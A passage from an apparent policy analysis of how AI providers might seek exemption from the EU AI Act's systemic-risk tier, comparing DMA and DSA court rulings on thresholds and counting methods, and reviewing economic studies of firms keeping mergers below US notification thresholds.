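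### How far the ByteDance reasoning carries over

The Commission has good reason to cite the ByteDance judgment when it rejects an AI provider's arguments, because the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act share wording. The provider would almost certainly bear the burden of proof, as ByteDance did, since both laws place it on the company in nearly the same words.

The DMA's standard of proof, a "high degree of plausibility", is less certain to carry over to the AI Act. In the passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, the General Court derived it from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in the DMA. Article 52 of the AI Act contains only "exceptionally", although the legislature adopted the Act two years after the DMA and could have copied both words. If the Court of Justice shares Advocate General Biondi's doubts about "exceptionally", which Schrepel reports, the standard will depend mainly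 on "manifestly", which Article 52 lacks.

The European Commission has put the word "manifestly" back through its guidelines. When a provider contests the presumption of high-impact capabilities, the Commission will ask whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. But the guidelines are not binding, and a provider could ask a court to rule that they require more than the Act does.

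Winning that point might not help the provider much. Under the DMA, a company whose arguments pass the "manifestly" test must still demonstrate, during a market investigation, that it does not meet the conditions for designation. Article 52 provides for no such investigation, so the Commission decides at the outset whether the provider has demonstrated that its model presents no systemic risks. The Commission could therefore reject a strong but incomplete case without the investigation that, on Biondi's reading, the DMA would require.

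Biondi's rule that a company must submit all its rebuttal evidence with its notification would be especially hard on AI providers. ByteDance could describe a service that had operated in Europe since 2018, but an AI provider that notifies before pre-training has no finished model to test. If a court applied the rule strictly, the provider would have to rely on forecasts and could not add real results later. The provider might get a second chance at the hearing on a draft rejection, but the Commission has not said whether it would accept new test results then. A court would have good reason to allow them, because the AI Act requires the notification before the best evidence can exist.

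One part of the ByteDance judgment favours providers. According to Wolters Kluwer, the General Court held that the Commission was wrong to dismiss ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant, although the error did not change the result. An AI provider could cite that finding if the Commission refused to consider an entire class of arguments.

### Safeguards do not count

The European Commission will not consider existing or planned mitigations when deciding whether to exempt a model. These would include training the model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. In the Commission's view, a model with these safeguards still poses risks that the provider must continuously assess and mitigate. The provider can count the safeguards towards the duties that apply to models over the line.

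The wording of Article 52 supports this position better than the DMA's would. The phrase "specific characteristics" more naturally describes the model itself than the controls around it, while the DMA refers to the circumstances in which a service operates. The position also has a practical basis, because a provider exempted for good safeguards would no longer have a duty under the Act to maintain them.

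The evidence that counts is about what the model can do, so a provider should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe the model's architecture and size, its training data and methods, its types of input and output, the tools it will use and how much material it can process at once. The Commission will consider how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has an easier case than one at 10^26.

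It is sometimes hard to tell whether a measure limits a model's capabilities or mitigates their risks. If a developer removes virology papers from the training data, the model may never learn the subject, and the Commission lists data curation among the facts relevant to capability. If the developer leaves the papers in and trains the model to refuse questions about them, that is a mitigation. Techniques that try to erase knowledge after training fall in between, because they may only make the knowledge harder to reach.

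The Commission will assess whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. A provider that notifies in January and releases in October may therefore have to compare its unfinished model with January's leading models, even if several competitors will have overtaken it by October.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the criteria for rebuttal as "qualitative and discretionary". This description is fair, since the Commission has named no reference model and no minimum gap from the frontier. A capability score like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues propose would give providers something more definite to argue about.

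### An invented case: a model for protein research

Suppose a company plans to train a model on protein structures, genetic sequences and the scientific papers about them, using 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Biologists will use the model to design proteins and will ask it questions in English.

The company should first ask whether its model is a general-purpose model. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained only to simulate weather or physical systems, which falls outside the definition even if its training compute exceeds the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A model that transcribes speech is also outside, although it generates text, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. If the protein model produced only molecular structures, the company could probably conclude that Article 52 did not apply. A model that reads papers and answers questions in English is harder to exclude, since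 it may also be able to summarise, translate and write code. The company decides to notify and ask for an exemption.

Its best argument is that compute measures how much arithmetic went into the model, whatever the subject, while the Act asks whether the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. To support this, the company trains three small versions on the same mix of data and gives them a broad test of academic knowledge:

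| Training compute | Score on the general test |
|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 24% |
| 10^22 FLOP | 27% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 30% |

The score rises by three percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. The full model will use 200 times as much as the largest trial, or about 2.3 tenfold steps, so the company forecasts a score of 30 + (2.3 × 3), or about 37%. The leading general-purpose models score about 90%. On this evidence, the planned model will be far below the frontier in general ability.

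The Commission's best reply is that the protein model could qualify on its abilities in biology alone. The Act refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, without specifying that a model must match them at everything. If the protein model is better than any general-purpose model at designing a toxin or altering a virus, it has a frontier capability in a field where misuse could harm public health across the EU. Its low score in history or law does not reduce that danger. The Commission could add that a forecast over a 200-fold increase in compute is uncertain, and that customers might restore some of the missing general ability with a little more training.

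The company could answer that this reading goes too far, because it would also put a mediocre model with one outstanding skill, such as translating Finnish, in the tier. A sensible limit is to count a single outstanding ability only if it could cause the large-scale harm that the Act defines as systemic risk. The Act does not state this limit, but the limit fits its definition of that risk, which includes foreseeable negative effects on public health and security.

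Three tests would do most to settle the case:

- The company could repeat the general test on a partly trained version, say at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, to check whether the score is following the forecast.
- Independent biologists could compare the model, with its safeguards off, with the leading general-purpose models on dangerous laboratory tasks.
- The company could give a copy 1% more training, or 2 × 10^23 FLOP, on general text and measure how quickly its other abilities improve.

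If the model did poorly on all three, the Commission should grant the exemption. If it did poorly on general knowledge but beat the leading models on the dangerous tasks, the Commission should refuse, because the reason for exempting a narrow model is that its narrowness makes it less dangerous. The biology test would matter most, but the company could not run any of the three before training the model. A decision at notification would therefore rest on weaker evidence, such as the forecast from the small trials.

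### No public exemption so far

No request for an exemption, or decision on one, has become public since the duties began in August 2025. The Commission also does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires.

Providers may have asked for exemptions without the public knowing. They submit their arguments confidentially, and Article 52 requires a list of the models in the tier but not of those the Commission has exempted. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. The Commission and a provider could settle a classification question in such a dialogue without a public decision. Under the DMA, by contrast, rivals knew which rebuttals the Commission had accepted, and Opera could challenge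 one in court.

Providers also have little reason to ask for an exemption. A request does not delay the duties, and the test results needed to support it overlap with the evaluations that the tier requires anyway. According to the same Commission page, most of the relevant providers have already signed the EU's code of practice and are following it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported adding a rebuttal mechanism, although Article 52(2) already provided one.

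### Who would examine a request

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 people a few days before enforcement began. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a total of 71 for two units of the AI Office, one responsible for regulation and compliance and the other for how the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the two units in 2027, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports the units. The whole office has more than 125 staff and well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

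Exemption requests alone would not overwhelm a unit of 36. If ten providers applied in a year and each case occupied three evaluators for two months, the work would take 60 person-months, or five full-time staff for the year, about a seventh of the unit. But those evaluators have other work. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office's requests of 24 August included extra questions for systemic-risk providers. The office has since had to look into the laboratory incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. A difficult case like the protein model would also need biologists, whom cybersecurity specialists could not easily replace.

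Article 52 has no deadline, so a busy office can leave a request unanswered. The model remains subject to the tier's duties in the meantime, so the delay burdens the provider without reducing public protection. A small staff is therefore less dangerous here than in enforcement, where a delay can leave a risky model on the market. The delay is still unfair to a provider with a good case, and the Commission's draft procedural rules may not help. The draft covers model evaluations and proceedings that could lead to fines, where providers would have at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* mentions no procedure for exemption requests.

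### Exemptions by category

The AI Act also exempts whole categories of models automatically. Providers of open-source models, for example, can skip some documentation if they meet conditions such as not charging for the model. They lose this exemption in the systemic-risk tier, so a developer of an open model above 10^25 FLOP must make the same case under Article 52 as any other developer. The Commission's refusal to count safeguards is especially well founded for such a model, because people who download it can remove the safeguards.

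IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that models still in research, development or prototyping are exempt from the whole Act. This exemption depends on what a company does with a model, so it can end on the day of release even if the model hasn't changed. Narrow models are outside the general-purpose rules because they cannot do a wide enough range of tasks.

A category exemption takes the authority almost no work to administer and gives developers an immediate answer. If weather models were exempt and 100 companies trained them above the threshold, none would have to file a request, and the Commission's evaluators could spend their time on more dangerous models. Under Article 52, each request needs its own evidence and decision, but the Commission can examine the particular model and make its acceptance conditional on the facts staying the same.

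The disadvantage of a category is that developers decide for themselves whether their models belong to it. If the protein model produced only molecular structures, its developer could decide that it was not general-purpose and never contact the Commission. The Commission could not designate it as a systemic-risk model either, because that power covers only general-purpose models. The lower threshold for biological models in President Biden's 2023 order would have covered such a model. The AI Act has no equivalent, so a specialised model could avoid the strictest rules without its developer requesting an exemption, even if it was more dangerous in biology than the general-purpose models still subject to them.

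## Court challenges to the line and to the method of counting

A company that cannot get an exemption can still sue, arguing that the authority counted wrongly or that the legislature had no right to set the threshold where it did. Companies have tried both arguments against the Digital Services Act (DSA), whose strictest tier starts at an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU. The DSA has no rebuttal procedure like the one ByteDance used to contest its gatekeeper status, so a platform above the threshold has little else to argue.

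### Zalando and the visitors it could not separate

Zalando, a Berlin fashion retailer, sells its own stock and lets other companies sell on its website through its Partner Programme. Only the partners' sales make Zalando an online platform under the DSA, because the Act's platform rules cover services that store and publish information from others. The Commission designated Zalando on 25 April 2023, counting more than 83 million monthly users. Zalando put the relevant figure at about 30 million, based on the value of the partners' sales.

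The EU's General Court ruled for the Commission on 3 September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), the count must include everyone exposed to information from the partners, such as product names, descriptions and photographs. Sales are a poor guide to that number, because someone who looks at a partner's shoes and then buys a coat from Zalando's own stock has seen the partner's information but adds nothing to the partner's sales.

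Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen partners' information. When it sold the same product as a partner, both offers appeared on one page, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing details such as a size. The court therefore allowed the Commission to treat all 83 million visitors as exposed to partners' information. To fall below the threshold, Zalando would have had to show that more than 38 million of them, or about 46%, had seen none. Making the platform bear this uncertainty is reasonable, since Zalando designed the website and was best placed to keep records.

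Zalando also argued that the law was too vague because the Commission had never used its power to adopt an official counting method. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) explains that the court rejected this argument because legal rules must be clear but need not remove every doubt about their meaning. Until the Commission adopts a method, each platform has to choose a reliable one that does not underestimate its users. Zalando complained that other companies counted differently, and the court suggested that this might show failings in those companies' compliance rather than in the Act.

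Platforms still have some freedom in how they count users. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act* reports that many ignore visits below a minimum duration, which ranges from 3 to 45 seconds. Zalando chose 10 seconds. Suppose 50 million people open a website each month, of whom 4 million leave within 10 seconds and another 4 million leave between 10 and 45 seconds. The website would have 46 million users with a 10-second minimum but 42 million with a 45-second minimum, so its choice of minimum would determine whether it is above the threshold.

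A platform cannot leave out people it knows it has exposed to its content merely because they have not registered, have bought nothing, have refused cookies or live in a country where it does not deliver. If it cannot identify repeat visitors or automated traffic without processing more personal data, it effectively has to overestimate its user numbers. The same law firm notes that many platforms publish no figure and state only that they are below the 45 million threshold, which the court did not criticise. That makes it hard for outsiders to check whether platforms are bunching just under the threshold.

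### Amazon's challenge to the threshold

Amazon accepted that it was above the threshold but argued that the threshold was unlawful for online marketplaces. The European Commission lists Amazon Store with 181.3 million monthly users, four times the threshold, so a different counting method would not have helped. The General Court of the European Union dismissed the case, *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission*, on 19 November 2025.

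The court agreed that designation interferes with the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects, because risk assessments, audits and changes to recommendation systems can be expensive and technically difficult. Such interference must be proportionate. But when a law involves political, economic and social choices, the court strikes it down only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" for its purpose, and the existence of a milder alternative is not enough to show that.

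Amazon, supported by a German e-commerce association, argued that the legislature could have used a milder alternative, either qualitative criteria or a rebuttable presumption like the one in the Digital Markets Act. Amazon also argued that, because the tier contains few platforms, examining each one would have cost the Commission little compared with what designation costs the companies.

The court replied that the Commission had considered qualitative criteria when preparing the law and had rejected them as less certain, slower and more expensive. Neither Amazon nor the association disputed that qualitative criteria would take longer and cost more, and the court treated this as sufficient. Amazon had asked the court to compare the Commission's extra work with the companies' costs, but it never did.

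Amazon gave no estimate of the cost of changing its computer systems, which did not help its case. The court added that consumer protection can justify even significant costs, and that mistakes in the Commission's impact assessment would not by themselves make the law disproportionate.

Amazon argued that it was treated unequally because illegal products are more common on small marketplaces, which escape the extra duties. The court answered that a large marketplace can expose far more people to such products, and that good checks in the past do not rule out future failures. The Commission takes a similar view of AI models when it refuses to count safeguards in an exemption request. Amazon also compared itself with retailers that sell only their own goods. The court found the two different because a marketplace publishes information from millions of sellers, without necessarily knowing the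 content, and the law limits its liability for that information.

Amazon's point about national platforms was stronger. A platform used by 9 million people in a country of 10 million could do serious harm to that country's elections and still be far below the threshold of 45 million. The court held that such a platform is less likely to create risks for the EU as a whole. That explains why the EU chose an EU-wide number, but the threshold still misses such platforms, and the judgment allows the legislature to accept that error.

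A direct challenge to the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably fail for the same reasons. The Act is milder in one respect, because Article 52 lets a provider argue for an exemption, which the Amazon judgment implies the legislature did not have to offer. An AI provider would have a better argument against the proxy itself, since training compute measures harm less directly than user numbers measure reach. But a court would ask whether compute is a manifestly inappropriate measure, and a crude proxy can pass that test.

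Neither judgment is final. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, records pending appeals to the Court of Justice by Zalando and Amazon, and a cross-appeal by the Commission in Amazon's case.

### How the Commission lost over its counting method

Designated platforms pay an annual fee that covers the Commission's costs of supervising them. Each platform's fee is roughly proportional to its number of users. If platforms with 100 million and 50 million users shared a bill of €30 million, they would pay €20 million and €10 million. Doubling both user counts would leave the fees unchanged, but if only one platform counted visits of a few seconds, it would pay too much.

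To avoid that problem, the Commission estimated every platform's users by a common method, using data from two analytics companies, SensorTower and Similarweb. It attached the method to the individual November 2023 decisions that set each fee. Meta and TikTok sued, and the General Court annulled their fee decisions on 10 September 2025, a week after the Zalando judgment.

In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union approved most of what the Commission had done. It held that the Commission had good reason to doubt that the platforms' own counts were consistent, and that it could use a common method and outside data. But the court found that the Commission had set out the method in the wrong legal form. Article 43 of the DSA requires the Commission to set out the detailed method for the fees in a delegated act, a binding measure that supplements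 a law. Before adopting one, the Commission must consult experts from the member states, and Parliament and the Council can object before it takes effect. The Commission had avoided that scrutiny by attaching the same document on the method to each decision.

The Commission argued that a detailed method in a delegated act would be counterproductive, because it might have to update the method every year. The court rejected this argument. The DSA's preamble gives market and technical change as a reason for using delegated acts.

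TikTok still owed a fee for 2023, and immediate refunds to it and other platforms could have left the Commission without money for supervision. The court therefore kept the decision in effect for up to 12 months after the judgment became final. The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission would adopt a delegated act and new fee decisions in that time. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Commission could also add the method to its existing delegated regulation on fees.

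The companies' victory was narrow because the court did not rule that their fees were too high, and the Commission could adopt the same method again in the correct form. Changing the form would not resolve Meta's further complaint that platforms that record a loss pay nothing, however many users they have, which leaves more for the others to pay.

### What this means for counting compute

The Commission's rules for counting training compute are in non-binding guidelines. An AI provider might cite the TikTok judgment to argue that a detailed counting method for a whole industry belongs in a delegated act instead.

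The wording of the laws makes this argument difficult. The DSA says that the Commission "shall" adopt a delegated act on fees, but only that it "may" adopt one on counting users for designation. In Zalando's case, the court upheld a designation although the Commission had never used that second power. Article 53(5) of the AI Act is closer to the designation rule, because it empowers but does not require the Commission to adopt delegated acts on how providers measure and calculate training compute for their technical documentation.

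Providers also have more freedom under the compute guidelines than platforms had under the fee method. The Commission used its own estimates to calculate every platform's fee, whatever the platform had reported. An AI provider may use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30%. If the Commission fined a provider for failing to notify, a court would have to decide under the AI Act itself whether the model exceeded the threshold, and the Commission could not win just by citing its guidelines.

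The risk to the Commission therefore depends on how closely each counting rule follows the Act. The Commission could easily defend counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, which recital 111 mentions. It would have more trouble defending a decision to treat a company as a provider only because the company modified a model using 40% of the model's original training compute. The one-third threshold appears in the guidelines but not in the Act, so the Commission would need evidence that the modification had significantly changed the model.

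For AI developers, the Zalando judgment may matter more than the fee cases because it deals with missing records. A company's chips might perform 1.3 × 10^25 operations during a project, of which the company says 4 × 10^24 went on exploratory research. The guidelines exclude such research, so the company would put the model at 9 × 10^24. If it kept no records that separate the research from the training, the Commission could follow the Zalando reasoning and count all 1.3 × 10^25.

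That reasoning is harder to reconcile with the treatment of ordinary measurement error. A platform must choose a method that does not underestimate its users, but an AI provider can compare its best estimate with the threshold without adding the 30% margin. The Commission could remove this difference by asking providers to compare the top of their range with the threshold. This would bring more models into the tier, including some that are actually below the threshold.

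The comparison with user counts holds only partly, because a platform has to guess whether two visits came from one person, and privacy law limits how much it can find out. A developer owns or rents the chips and can log what they do. Its uncertainty more often comes from poor records, so a court has less reason to be lenient.

### Services that move across the line

A platform's reported user count can fall below the threshold after designation. The Commission designated the pornography sites Pornhub, Stripchat and XVideos in December 2023, and a fourth, XNXX, became subject to the strictest rules in July 2024. In February 2025, all four reported fewer users than six months earlier, and only XNXX was still above the threshold of 45 million, according to heise online's *Digital Services Act*.

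Galaxus' *Due to alleged measurement errors porn platforms report massively fewer users* reports the sites' explanation that they had begun to measure more precisely, but suggests that they might be trying to escape the rules. Both could be true. XVideos had already fallen from 150 million users to 84 million in 2024, and age checks may drive some visitors away. A sudden fall across four competitors looks suspicious, but it is impossible to tell from the totals alone whether visitors left or the sites stopped counting them.

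Stripchat asked the Commission to remove it from the tier. The European Commission's *Commission opens investigations to safeguard minors from pornographic content under the DSA* states that the site had been below the threshold for an uninterrupted year. The Commission ended the designation in May 2025, and the extra duties lapsed four months later. Because a platform must stay below the threshold for a year, it cannot leave the tier after a brief drop in users, and the Commission assesses the numbers itself. Pornhub also reported a user figure below 45 million in February 2025, but Peers still included it among the designated platforms in October 2026.

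Stripchat's operator, Technius, continued its lawsuit against the platform's DSA designation after the Commission ended it. The Commission's decision ended the designation only for the future, while an annulment would have cancelled it from the beginning. At a hearing in November 2025, the company argued that new data showed Stripchat should never have been designated (Brandstätter, 2025, *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*). The General Court found that Technius still had an interest in suing (InfoEUROPA, 2026, *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión*), but it upheld the designation on 14 October 2026, according to Baldari's *Il Tribunale UE conferma* (2026). Technius has also sued over a supervisory fee that the Commission set in November 2025, six months after ending the designation (Digital Policy Alert, *Technius filed lawsuit over supervisory fee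 applicable to Stripchat*).

Removal on these terms could not work for AI models, because training compute is cumulative. If a model has used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that total can never decrease, even if the model falls far behind its competitors or few people still use it.

Services also move up into the "very large" categories, which carry additional duties. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. All three had declared at least 45 million monthly users, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. They have until January 2027 to meet the additional duties.

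ChatGPT's designation means that the same company can be subject to both kinds of threshold, one for the reach of its service and one for the capabilities of its models. The DSA's user count would not include a model that OpenAI keeps for internal research, because such a model has no public users.

### From designation to judgment

The table gives the time from the Commission's decision to the General Court's judgment, rounded to the nearest month. It includes two DMA cases for comparison.

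| Case | Commission's decision | Judgment | Months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zalando (DSA) | April 2023 | September 2025 | 28 | Designation upheld |
| Amazon (DSA) | April 2023 | November 2025 | 31 | Designation upheld |
| Stripchat (DSA) | December 2023 | October 2026 | 34 | Designation upheld |
| Meta and TikTok (DSA fees) | November 2023 | September 2025 | 21 | Fee decisions annulled |
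| ByteDance (DMA) | September 2023 | July 2024 | 10 | Designation upheld |
| Meta (DMA) | September 2023 | June 2026 | 33 | Upheld for Messenger, annulled for Marketplace |

The three DSA designation cases took an average of 31 months, much longer than AI companies take to replace their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and, by November, GPT-6.2 Astra. That is about one new model every three months, or roughly ten in 31 months. If the training compute of leading models grew fourfold each year, the rate Heim and Koessler described in 2024, it would increase about 36-fold in that time.

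An appeal takes even longer. ByteDance's was still undecided more than two years after the company filed it. A provider that disputes the compute count for one model could therefore win after it has withdrawn that model from the market. The ruling would still help the provider by settling how to count compute for later models.

A lawsuit does not normally suspend the duties, so court delays mainly hurt the company. Amazon obtained an exception in September 2023, when a judge suspended its duty to publish a repository of the advertisements on its store, but the Vice-President of the Court of Justice reversed that order in March 2024. A six-month suspension is short for a store that has operated for decades, but it could cover most of the time in which an AI model is among the most advanced, which is when its risks are least understood.

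Even ByteDance's expedited case took eight months, enough time at OpenAI's recent pace for two or three new models.

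## How merging companies stay below notification thresholds

A company can avoid an obligation by staying below its threshold, without seeking an exemption or going to court. The best measurements of how companies do this come from merger law, because commercial databases record tens of thousands of deals and the US notification threshold is a published dollar figure. Economists can compare similar deals on either side of the threshold, and the same kind of deal before and after Congress more than tripled it in 2001.

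### What a company gains by not notifying

A merger below the US threshold can still be illegal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice can challenge any merger that harms competition, even after it closes, but they have to learn about it first. Before Congress required notification in 1976, they relied mainly on the press. Senator Philip Hart, who introduced the bill, warned that the authorities might miss a merger if the Wall Street Journal missed it, as Wollmann recalls in *How to Get Away with Merger*.

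Discovering a merger late is a problem because merged companies are hard to separate. *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) gives the example of El Paso Natural Gas, which bought its only potential rival in a market. The government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

According to *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2024), the authorities investigated only 169 of the 1,637 mergers reported in 2020, or about 10%. But a filing can draw attention to the buyer's later deals, so a company that plans a series of purchases has a reason to avoid filing for the first one.

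Companies whose mergers fall below the threshold also have a reason not to announce them. Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, notes that law firms warn clients that a public announcement can alert the authorities. About 60% of the 123,000 US deals he examined from 1994 to 2011 had no published price. After the threshold rose in 2001, deals without a published price increased by nearly 50% relative to deals with one. The Becker Friedman Institute describes a similar pattern at a threshold for disclosure to investors, where the share of mergers between rivals falls sharply once a purchase exceeds 10% of the buyer's assets.

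### Why a deal's reported size is flexible

The buyer and seller negotiate the price, and both may want it below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is $100 million and a buyer is willing to pay $104 million for a private company. The buyer could offer $97 million in cash, a job that pays the founder $4 million more than the founder could earn elsewhere, and insurance and legal protections worth $3 million to the sellers. Together, the founder and sellers still receive $104 million in value, but the stated price is $97 million.

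The buyer could instead use an earnout, a later payment that depends on how the business performs. If it pays $90 million at once and promises another $20 million if sales reach a target, the value of the deal depends on how likely the business is to reach that target. At a 40% chance, the promise is worth $8 million and the deal $98 million, while at 60% the deal is worth $102 million. Aggarwal and Baxamusa point out that the buyer makes this valuation itself, although it must follow common practice.

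Some mid-sized deals fall below the thresholds for the parties' sales and assets without any manipulation, because accounting rules keep most internally developed software, research and know-how off a company's balance sheet. Hundreds of acquisitions a year go unreported for this reason, mostly in pharmaceuticals and technology, according to *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital* (Kepler, McClure and Stewart, 2024). The parties' size no longer matters for deals above $535.5 million (HSF Kramer, *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance*, 2026). An AI start-up with a valuable model but few recorded assets or sales could therefore sell for $400 million without a filing.

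### What happened when Congress raised the threshold

In February 2001, the US merger notification threshold rose from $15 million to $50 million. The FTC and DOJ (2002) counted 2,376 reported deals in fiscal year 2001, about 52% fewer than the year before. They attributed the fall largely to the new threshold, although the old rules still applied for the first four months of that fiscal year, which began in October 2000. Morzenti (2023), in *Antitrust Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation*, puts the fall between 2000 and 2002 at 70%.

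Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, asked whether companies also changed which mergers they attempted. He divided more than 57,000 deals from 1994 to 2011 into those the change had newly exempted and larger ones that still required notification. Within each group, he separated mergers between companies in the same industry from all others.

As a hypothetical example of the comparison, suppose that among the newly exempt deals, mergers between rivals grow by 40% and other mergers by 10%, while among the larger deals both kinds grow by 10%. A booming economy would have raised all four growth rates, and a general enthusiasm for buying rivals would have raised the growth of mergers between rivals among the larger deals too. The extra 30 percentage points are therefore probably due to the exemption.

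Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, while mergers between rivals in that group rose sharply. The increase was 324 mergers a year, according to Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018). The companies bought had average revenue of about $15.4 million, so those acquired in the extra mergers over ten years had combined revenue of about $50 billion (324 × 10 × $15.4 million). The result barely changed when Wollmann excluded software companies, or when he excluded deals above $150 million to make the exempt and non-exempt groups more alike.

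Stapp accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but argues that Wollmann's study cannot show they did any harm. Wollmann treated companies as rivals if they had the same four-digit industry code, but such industries are usually much broader than the markets in which companies compete. For example, two funeral homes a thousand miles apart have the same code but do not compete for customers. Stapp cites a study of price-fixing cases that selected 19 industries thought to correspond well to real markets. In 16 of them, the industry was still at least ten times the size of the affected market. He also notes that the authorities blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 after it, too few to show whether enforcement had weakened.

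Wollmann's later work on kidney dialysis answers much of this objection. Patients need treatment several times a week, so clinics compete only with others nearby, which let him measure each local market directly. He examined about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, about half of them reportable. When a reportable purchase would have created a highly concentrated local market, the FTC forced a sale of the clinic in up to about 90% of cases. The FTC almost never did so when such a purchase was exempt, even where the buyer gained a monopoly.

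Patients fared worse after exempt purchases that greatly reduced local competition. Survival fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and the share of patients admitted to hospital rose by 4 points from 64%. Wollmann estimates that making every dialysis merger reportable would have produced benefits of about $2.1 billion, mostly from longer lives, and cost the authorities $10 million. The estimate leaves out companies' filing costs, but these would have to be very large to outweigh the benefits.

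Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum (2023), however, found no evidence that hospital prices rose more after unreported mergers than after reported ones. *In the Shadow of Antitrust Enforcement* covers 558 hospital mergers from 2009 to 2016, after which prices rose by about 5% on average. They identified reported mergers from the FTC's records, which is more reliable than inferring them from deal size, as Wollmann did. They suggest that insurers, who pay the hospitals' bills, may have told the authorities about harmful mergers that the companies had not reported.

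The two findings are compatible if notification matters most when nobody else is likely to report the merger. A hospital merger is public and affects large insurers that have lawyers. When one dialysis clinic buys another, people outside the town may not notice.

Studies of innovation mostly support Wollmann's findings. Morzenti found that mergers between rivals that escaped notification after 2001 led to 30% less innovation, measured by patents, than mergers that companies still had to report. The harm was clear in pharmaceuticals but less clear among large technology companies, which more often bought businesses in neighbouring markets and sometimes innovated more as a result.

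### Bunching below the threshold

Wollmann's study shows that companies attempt more mergers when they do not have to report them. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart looked for evidence that companies also adjust the price of a deal to avoid reporting it. They found about 40% more deals just below the US threshold than they would expect from the number of deals at other prices.

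CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021), the researchers' own summary, describes how they tested this with US deals from 2001 to 2019. An obvious objection to treating such bunching as avoidance is that people like round numbers. Wollmann's appendix shows how strong that preference is around the 2001 threshold:

| Deal value | Number of deals |
|---|---|
| Exactly $45 million | 200 |
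| $49.75 million to just under $49.85 million | 5 |
| $49.85 million to just under $49.95 million | 7 |
| Exactly $50 million | 293 |
| $50.05 million to just under $50.15 million | 9 |
| $50.15 million to just under $50.25 million | 10 |
| Exactly $55 million | 142 |

Wollmann concluded that a sudden change in the number of deals at $50 million could not serve as evidence, because companies would often have chosen that price even without a threshold. But since 2005 the threshold has changed every year, usually to a figure that nobody would choose for its own sake. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found that the cluster of deals just below the threshold moved with it. They found no cluster below the following year's threshold, and none among hotel and real estate deals, which are exempt from notification whatever their size. These results make it unlikely that a preference for round numbers explains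 the cluster.

The contracts show that buyers paid less for the company itself and offered other benefits in return. Deals just below the threshold more often included earnouts, extended insurance for the target's directors, and limits on the buyer's right to claim damages if the seller had broken the terms. The target's chief executive was also more likely to keep a job with the buyer. These terms resemble those in the invented $97 million deal, but each has ordinary commercial uses, and no single contract proves an intention to avoid review.

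Kepler, Naiker and Stewart also found signs of harm. When two direct competitors merged just below the threshold, their remaining rivals' share prices rose, which suggests that investors expected weaker competition. Investors might also have expected those rivals to attract takeover bids, so the retail price data are more persuasive. After these mergers, prices rose for products that the merging companies' rivals also sold.

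Pricing deals just below the threshold seems to depend on the target's value not being public. Aggarwal and Baxamusa found no bunching of deals there when the target was a listed company, whose value anyone can look up and whose shareholders must vote on the deal. But unreported mergers of listed companies were still followed by lower research spending and fewer patents than reported mergers of similar size. A threshold can therefore let harmful deals through even when nobody has manipulated the price.

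A master's thesis by Olivier Defoor and Timon Denayer, summarised by Financial Forum, repeated the test on nearly 10,000 deals from 2004 to 2023 and found the same cluster of deals just below the threshold. All-cash deals were more than twice as likely as others to fall there. Deals by private equity funds often fell there too, but mainly because the funds usually pay in cash.

All of these studies depend on deals with a known price, but the price of most deals is unknown. If companies that deliberately keep deals under the threshold also tend to hide the price, the 40% excess understates the number of such deals.

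### Drugs that buyers stopped developing

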